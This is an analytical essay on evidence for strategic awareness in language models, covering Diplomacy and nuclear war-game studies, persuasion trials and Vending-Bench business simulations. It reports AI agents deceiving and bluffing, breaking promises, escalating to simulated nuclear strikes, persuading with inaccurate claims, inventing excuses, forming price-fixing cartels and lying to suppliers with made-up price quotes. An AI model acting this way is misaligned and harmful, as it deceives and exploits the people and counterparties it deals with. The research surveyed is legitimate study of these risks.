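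In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the major powers of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet. A player wins by holding 18 of them. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended province requires support from another unit, which often belongs to a neighbour. Players negotiate in private, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't require them to keep promises. Everyone needs allies early, but only one player can win outright, so a good player must judge when an ally would gain more from betrayal.

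Cicero, a program from Meta, reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program and needed a lot of data from human games (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). Wongkamjan and colleagues later attributed its success mainly to better strategy, not better communication. Cicero therefore resembles Carlsmith's automated chief executive, whose language model did not do the planning by itself. Later systems such as DipLLM still needed some training on the game, but less than Cicero.

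Another program, Diplodocus, learned to court an ally through its moves alone. It plays a version without messages, so players have no other way to infer one another's intentions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes professional players' reactions to it. When it played Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, it began mainly with ships and committed itself so heavily to one alliance that its moves amounted to a proposal. One player has adopted a milder version of this opening but finds the full one "uncomfortably committal".

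### General models and a better prompt

Duffy and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models could play the full game of Diplomacy, including messages, without any training on it. Their software described the board in text and listed the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally did better, and scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with a general ranking of chatbots. But between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid.

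Good relations with other players didn't always improve a model's score. OpenAI's o3 stayed popular even as its army grew, but it scored about the same as another model, Kimi-K2. When nobody could send messages, o3 did clearly better than Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies in the games with messages.

They also used GPT-4o to check whether four models kept their promises. On average, the models broke between 35 and 51 percent of them. Some of these apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The models broke 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's units, and untrained models often write support orders incorrectly. GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

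Much of the weak play came from caution. Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to hold their positions 59 percent of the time. Duffy and colleagues revised the prompt three times, eventually telling the model "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small then held 24 percent of the time. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small won 9 games in 10 as France, up from 3 in 10.

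A new prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so Devstral-Small must already have been able to find winning moves. It mostly seems to have lacked the judgment that attacking works in this game, which people supplied after watching models play too cautiously. This supports the view that reading gives a model workable strategies without teaching it when to use them. However, the final prompt also made the model list the centres it planned to capture and gave it more examples of support orders, so part of the gain may have come from clearer instructions. Constant attack also works more easily when the opponents are small models that may themselves be too cautious, and a player who never defended might soon lose to experienced people.

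Models also negotiate differently from people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, classified messages from human games by eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations were weak (at most 0.24), however, and players with better prospects may have had more to discuss.

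Li and colleagues then had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies at 1,000 points in those games. All three fell short of people on subtler tactics, such as reassuring a partner or sharing personal thoughts. One of them, trained to imitate a reasoning model, also differed markedly from people in how it discussed moves and shared information. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from successful players brought the models closer to the human pattern. The models didn't play any games, so the result shows that a model can learn a negotiating style from transcripts, but not that the style helps it win.

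### A nuclear crisis between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied a contest with much higher imaginary stakes. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

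On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and its own abilities, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a *signal*, the action it claimed to intend, and chose its real action, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models didn't see. Both sides acted at the same time, and whichever escalated further generally gained territory. A lead of five points ended the game.

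Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once its actions reached nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had signalled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, whatever the stakes.

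GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and could explain what was wrong with its play. In one game, it wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", but it kept playing the same way and went on to lose.

This looks like the knowing-doing gap found in laboratory games, but GPT-5.2 may also have had a goal other than victory. In another game, its stated objective was to win back territory while avoiding "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". A leader who would rather lose a border region than risk nuclear war acts on their beliefs by holding back. Payne suggests that this preference came from training on human ratings, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. Misjudgment also contributed, because GPT-5.2 tended to overestimate its opponents' restraint.

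GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive under a deadline. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

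A planner should take more risks near a deadline, because holding back no longer leaves a chance to recover later and the opponent has little time to retaliate. So GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is some evidence that it was using a model of its position, at least when playing a national leader. But the deadline games also used different stories from the open-ended ones. In one, each side read in its prompt that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the two.

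### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Two of Payne's results are easy to confuse because both are 95 percent. In 95 percent of games, *both* sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert or moving weapons forward. In 95 percent of games, *at least one* side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning an attack on a military target. The highest levels were much rarer:

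| Level reached or passed | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Even the figures for tactical strikes may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on Payne's scale, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything still passed the tactical level.

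The simulation also included random accidents, which pushed some nuclear-level actions further up the scale. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a lesser option. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

### How much the rules explain

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. But the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and several of the stories included warnings that backing down would bring further challenges or defections by allies. Conceding would have been a poor move in this game, so the result is weak evidence of whether these models would concede when it made sense.

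In Payne's simulation, each model had to give a signal and an action separately on every turn. It also had to judge its opponent's credibility, and could see how often the opponent's past signals and actions had matched. Payne also describes the models' deception as spontaneous, but with this design it would be surprising if no model had tried a bluff.

It isn't clear that a signal could mislead anyone about the action it accompanied. Payne writes in one place that players had to decide whether to trust a signal before seeing the other side's action, and in another that they saw the signal only on the following turn. If the second account is right, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but couldn't disguise its current move.

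One of Payne's main examples of deception is weaker still. GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then reached all-out war on turn 19. But it had both signalled and chosen a campaign of several tactical strikes, which an accident escalated. Accidents affected at most 15 percent of nuclear-level actions, too few to explain Claude's pattern, so its honesty does seem to have depended on the stakes.

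Models were much more restrained when they had no opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers.

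Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so each contained about 32 choices. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include one. That is about half of Payne's figure, and the rest presumably comes from the rules, the stories and an opponent who is also escalating.

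Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Payne ran a handful of games for each pair of models. A claim such as "GPT-5.2 wins under pressure" would need many repetitions of each game before anyone could rely on it.

### Human opponents

A model that does well against other models may only have learned what to expect from players like itself. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore put people and models in the same game, a simplified version of the conquest game Risk. Four players compete to be the first to control two secretly assigned regions. They see only the territory they hold or border, and they make private, non-binding deals.

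Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI agents, and won 41.5 percent. When AI agents took over the same starting positions, they won 22 percent on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent. The best model did about as well as people who had played the game at most a few times, but its opponents were other AI agents, so this doesn't show how it would do against people.

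The people also bargained harder. For every 100 deals, they promised to send troops to an opponent about 6 times, compared with 38 for the average agent and 52 for Gemini. The people kept 65 percent of their agreements, while Gemini kept 78 percent.

O'Neill and colleagues used these differences to write new prompts for the agents. Telling an agent to bargain more aggressively, or to seek more support, raised its win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent. Telling it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7 percent. As in Diplomacy, the agents could play better, but people had to work out what the agents were doing wrong.

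Social deduction games test deception more directly, because some players have a secret role that the others try to uncover. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. Another model read the transcripts and tried to name the two secret killers. It correctly named at least one of them in 52 percent of its attempts on the GPT-4o games and 59 percent on the human games.

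Kao and colleagues conclude that the models were better deceivers, but the evidence is weak. Random guessing would have succeeded slightly less often in the GPT-4o games, and in transcripts that ran to the fourth day, the killers in those games were easier to catch. The models also wrote about 110 words per message, while the people wrote six, so the detector's results may reflect the amount and kind of text rather than the quality of the lies.

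Deception doesn't necessarily help players win, either. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors try to eliminate a crew without being caught. The players, all copies of Llama 3.2, mostly deceived one another by being vague and seldom told outright lies. They deceived more when under suspicion, but deception wasn't reliably linked to winning. Llama 3.2 is weak by current standards, so newer models may benefit more from lying.

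People can also learn a model's habits. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a live game in which middle-school pupils tried to identify the AI player. Their odds of voting correctly were about 50 percent higher on the second day than on the first, apparently because they remembered how the AI behaved. An administrator who works with the same AI purchasing agent for months would have a similar chance to learn its habits, which a tournament between models can't reproduce.

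### Playing a leader and having power

Payne treats what the models wrote about themselves as evidence of self-awareness, but some of it came from the description of the character they were playing. The prompt described one leader, Premier Beta, as unpredictable, cunning and pragmatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used intentionally, and Claude referred to its own "cunning and pragmatic nature".

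The persona view would predict this. Payne responds to a related worry, that the Cold War setting shaped the results, by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings and kept their distinctive styles on both sides of the conflict. So behavior depends on the model as well as the role it plays. But a model's description of the premier's temperament isn't evidence that the model understands its own temperament.

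The games show that models can forecast opponents, bargain and manage a reputation in an assigned role without training on the specific game. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that political skill comes only from practice. But post-training also shaped these models, so the results don't prove that reading was enough.

It is much harder to draw conclusions from games about a model's own position. Winning a game doesn't give a model more permissions, memory or computing power. The prompt also makes clear that power is at stake and lists the available moves, so a game can't show whether a model would notice a chance to gain power while doing an unrelated task. A model that plays a ruthless premier might never think of raising its own spending limit. GPT-5.2's restraint when playing a national leader is also weak evidence of what it would do with access to real systems.

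A game would more closely resemble the model's own situation if one of the prizes affected the model itself. For example, holding a certain province could let the model write out more reasoning on later turns, with the rules mentioning this only in passing. A model that understood the benefit should fight harder for the province early, when many turns remain, than near the end. It might want the extra reasoning only to win as France, but strategic awareness doesn't require any further goal.

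## Persuasion as a case of textual knowledge becoming influence

A model that persuades someone has had a real effect, whereas winning a war game changes nothing outside the game. Persuasion is also the clearest test of whether knowledge from text can become influence. A model can persuade entirely in writing, and its training text includes advice on persuasion as well as many examples of it in speeches, sermons and advertisements. Researchers can measure the effect with a randomised trial. They compare people who talk to a model that argues for a position with a control group, which might talk to a model about something unrelated.

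### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model raised agreement 9.4 points above the control group. Talking to GPT-4o had 41 percent more effect than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

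Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. More than 2,300 people took part, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research. Their support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this increase remained a month later. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, ratings of the candidates moved by about ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

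Lin and colleagues also asked the Americans how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. This comparison makes each model's effect look larger, because the other group had heard arguments for the opposing candidate. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris model, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points during the session. Both figures also measure stated intentions rather than votes.

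Studies comparing models with human persuaders have disagreed, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Human volunteers in such studies may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People taking a quiz earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader and 59.9 percent when a person was. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent with a person.

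These persuaders were ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The newer AI models in these trials beat every group:

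| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement above control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54 percent more factual claims, but their small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

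Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The software also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have made them slower than they would be in a real campaign.

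The AI therefore probably won by supplying more material rather than by judging people better. But even a tie with coached champions, like the results of the strategy games, is evidence against the view that political skill comes only from practice. In both cases, though, post-training had also shaped the models.

### Size, training, personal details and facts

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues varied several things that might make a model more persuasive:

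| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A prompt to supply facts, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, which could be chance |
| Details about the person | 0.4 |

The effect of size is the best evidence that reading alone teaches persuasion. The researchers briefly trained a set of open models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, with no special training in persuasion. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added 1.8 points to these models' persuasive effect. Even a model with 8 billion parameters moved people by about 6 points.

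Among commercial models, however, size made no reliable difference. The newer of two GPT-4o versions, apparently the same size, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. That is slightly more than the study's trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. The gain must have come from post-training, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI added new knowledge or made the model more likely to use knowledge it already had.

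The method of choosing among drafts is easier to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply, and the second model picked one. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching or exceeding that of the older GPT-4o. The small model's weights hadn't changed, so it could already write the better replies but not reliably select them. The second model learned which replies worked from records of real people's reactions.

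That supports the view that reading supplies possible strategies and feedback selects among them. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect. Choosing among drafts helped commercial models much less, with an average gain of about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar.

Details about the person being persuaded mattered surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues added people's opinions and their reasons to the prompt, and trained models on details such as age and party, but no method gained as much as a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These models didn't seem to need the kind of insight into a particular king's fears or wants that partly explains a courtier's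 success.

The models did need facts to persuade people. Prompts based on well-known techniques, such as "moral reframing", which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The prompt to supply evidence did best, and each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The AI that beat the debaters used fewer emphatic words than they did, although Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude won by expressing more conviction.

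So the knowledge that persuaded people was mostly about subjects such as housing or immigration, not about how influence works. Much of it must have come from pretraining, though the system that Lin and colleagues used could also search the web. Facts aren't always decisive. In Canada, telling the model to avoid them cut the rise in people intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no clear difference for his opponent, Mark Carney.

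Models also didn't make full use of facts until people told them to. When told only to be persuasive, they made fewer claims and persuaded people less. Like the overcautious models in Diplomacy, they seemed unable to identify which approach would work.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the 2025 trials, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with the prompt to supply facts, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

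False claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More persuasive models aren't always less accurate, since larger models, which were more persuasive, were also more accurate when their post-training was the same.

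People were poor at noticing the errors. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied (0.05). A persuader who never meets the same person again therefore has little to lose by being wrong.

Someone who needs a lasting ally has more to lose by giving unreliable advice. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude became less persuasive over successive questions while the human persuaders did not, apparently because quiz takers discovered that its advice was unreliable. Reputation can also matter before a conversation begins. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a trial in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics if they had been warned that it was politically biased.

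### From a changed opinion to an action

Power usually depends on what people do, so changing someone's opinion is only useful to a power-seeker if that person then gives money, grants access or takes a risk. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions in each, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. To count as a signatory, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation.

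About seven minutes with a persuasive model raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation an extra 4.9 percent of their study bonus, or about 8 pence.

But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the worst of eight at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that had people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the techniques added 23.7.

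Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. In politics, too, getting supporters to turn out takes different work from converting opponents. Scores for winning arguments may therefore overstate how useful a high-scoring model is for gaining power and understate how useful a low-scoring one is.

A later experiment in the contest with human experts compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Claude, which was prompted to explain what donations achieve, made the same request. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence.

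Hackenburg and colleagues later contacted the participants again. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

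These actions all required little effort or sacrifice, and people had to take each of them only once. An ally has to keep helping, sometimes to their own disadvantage and after hearing from the other side. A purchasing agent's ally, for example, would be an administrator who raises its spending limit, defends the decision to a manager and still trusts the agent next month. None of these trials tested for such lasting support. They also paired strangers, and people may respond differently to someone they know.

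### When people can ignore the persuader

Participants in most of these trials had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it, whereas people outside an experiment can leave a message unread. During the 2026 campaign for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 of them, less than one percent, replied.

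Other campaigns have had similar results. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, said some people talk to its agent for hours. But the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred messages.

With so few replies, the number of people reached can matter more than the effect on each one, as the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues. If 3 in every 100 people who answered the Wisconsin assistant had changed their vote, the campaign would have gained about 300 votes. An advertisement that all 1.1 million people saw would have gained 1,100 votes by changing the vote of only one person in a thousand.

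Attracting an audience also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. A saving of that size would help a campaign but would not transform politics.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a chatbot that people already use could change their opinions without their knowledge. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

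As the title says, the secret arguments had little effect, even though familiarity and repetition might make the chatbot more persuasive than a stranger in a survey. People may seldom raise a given economic policy with a chatbot, so the result could reflect a lack of opportunities more than a lack of skill.

### What the persuader did not have to work out

In all of these trials, people had already made the main strategic decisions. They chose the position, petition or charity, recruited the audience and provided the channel. For American participants, Lin and colleagues included in the prompt each person's preferred candidate, likelihood of voting, most important issue or trait, and explanation of why it mattered. In the petition experiments, people also decided that the model should conceal its attempt to persuade, and wrote that instruction into the prompt.

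A model can do all this without representing its own power. It needs to know about the issue and predict which replies will work, but it doesn't need to know who can shut it down or what more computing power would let it do. So although the trials show that knowledge from text can produce influence, they provide almost no evidence of strategic awareness as Carlsmith defines it. A system could also have strategic awareness and be a poor persuader, if it knew whose support it needed but couldn't win it.

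Some versions let the model decide a little more. The most successful petition prompt let it choose its own techniques, and the secret chatbot had to recognise opportunities in a conversation. These were tactical decisions about how to pursue an assigned goal with an assigned person. Strategic awareness would show in earlier decisions, such as whose opinion is worth changing and what to ask them for.

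The models also gained nothing they could use later. Save the Children received the donations, and the campaigning organisations received the signatures and email addresses. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could shift power toward those who can afford to deploy it, or toward the companies that control the models and decide which positions they argue for.

A purchasing agent seeking a higher spending limit would have to work out for itself that the administrator's decision affects what it can do, decide what to ask for, and avoid claims that would damage its credibility for the next request. The ability to write a persuasive message would help once it had done this. Even then, 37 factual claims may work better on a stranger discussing housing policy than on an administrator who can check the invoices.

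## What agents do in open-ended settings

In the persuasion trials, people had already decided whom the model should talk to and what it should ask for. An agent that runs a business has to make those decisions itself, and it can't spend wasted money later. Such work is a better test of strategic awareness, provided we check whether the agent represented its own position, whether that shaped its choice, and whether it was right about the result. An agent can pass the first two checks and fail the third if, for example, it notices that it is losing influence and responds by seeking the support of someone who can't help.

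### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each step was easy, but the models' performance often deteriorated over a long run. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted on a mistaken view of its own position. It concluded that its business had closed, then tried to report the machine's continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

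*Vending-Bench 2*, from Petersson's company Andon Labs, is a longer and harsher version of *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, and it has tools for notes and reminders. Suppliers may overcharge it, change the terms after agreeing to them or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

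Current models rarely lose track of the task as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515. But the score is only the final bank balance. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a similar test across several sites, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A high balance could come from judging suppliers shrewdly or from restocking steadily.

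Real customers gave an early agent much more trouble. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the agent Claudius. It could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack (Willison, *Project Vend*). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

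One employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when almost all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Laboratory games show the same gap between knowing and doing. A shopkeeper that understood its own position would also have foreseen that customers who won one concession would learn to ask for another.

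The agent Claudius promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff, then invented a meeting with them to explain the episode as an April Fools' joke. Its prompt had told it that it was a digital agent, but it didn't use that information. Anthropic concluded in the original *Project Vend* report that it "would not hire Claudius".

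Customers usually had more leverage than the agent in this setting. The shop later became profitable with newer models and better tools, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate the agent.

Starting a business from nothing seems harder still. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and run them in the real world. The page lists 15, including one that prints funeral programmes on the day of the order. All 15 were losing money, with 12 sales and $2,742 in losses between them. Many new businesses lose money at first, so the result isn't damning, but it is far short of $15,515 in a simulation where customers walk past the machine every day whatever the agent does.

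### Cartels and invented quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately. According to a summary by Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. It persuaded three competing models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

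The agents were not asked to form a cartel, but the rules made one attractive. Under the single-player version's prompt, only the agent's bank balance counts. *Andon Labs*, an entry in a third party's notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an arena prompt with a threat to shut down agents that earned too little. Similar behaviour has appeared under other rules. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which, without any suggestion to collude, every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on price floors, and some took turns at the profitable trades.

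GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel and then undercut it, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026). The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose that three agents each run one machine, and that 300 customers split evenly among the machines when prices are equal. At the agreed price, each agent earns 100 × $0.65 = $65. If the cheapest machine attracts everyone, its owner earns 300 × $0.64 = $192, at least until the others respond.

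So Sol represented its position relative to its rivals, and this apparently determined its offer and its price. It's less clear that betrayal helped it, since Sol won only narrowly and nobody knows how it would have done if it had kept its word. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

The most explicit plan for power came from Claude Fable 5, which intended to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Control over a rival's supplies would be useful for several later purposes, including dictating the rival's prices. The plan fits Carlsmith's definition well, at least within the game, if the forecast of dependence was accurate, which the plan alone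 doesn't establish. Andon Labs could test whether the model was planning around its future power by giving it the same opportunity in the first month and in the last week of the year. A model that was planning this way should lose interest in the last week, when dependence would be worth very little.

Willingness to form cartels has not risen steadily with capability. In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more, which may explain part of the difference. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 evidently understood what a cartel is for, so its refusals reflect its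 inclinations more than its understanding.

Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers. In one run, its supplier refused to discount a soda that the model was buying for $1.35. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so these were not memory errors.

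The invented price quotes are the clearest evidence in these simulations for a positive answer to the three questions. The agent understood that a buyer's bargaining position depends on what alternatives the seller thinks the buyer has, it acted on that, and the price fell. Opus 4.6 had earlier won a 40 percent price cut by claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier. But the suppliers were simulated too, and they seem to have taken a stranger's word about prices, whereas a real wholesaler might ask for proof of a quote 26 percent below the going rate.

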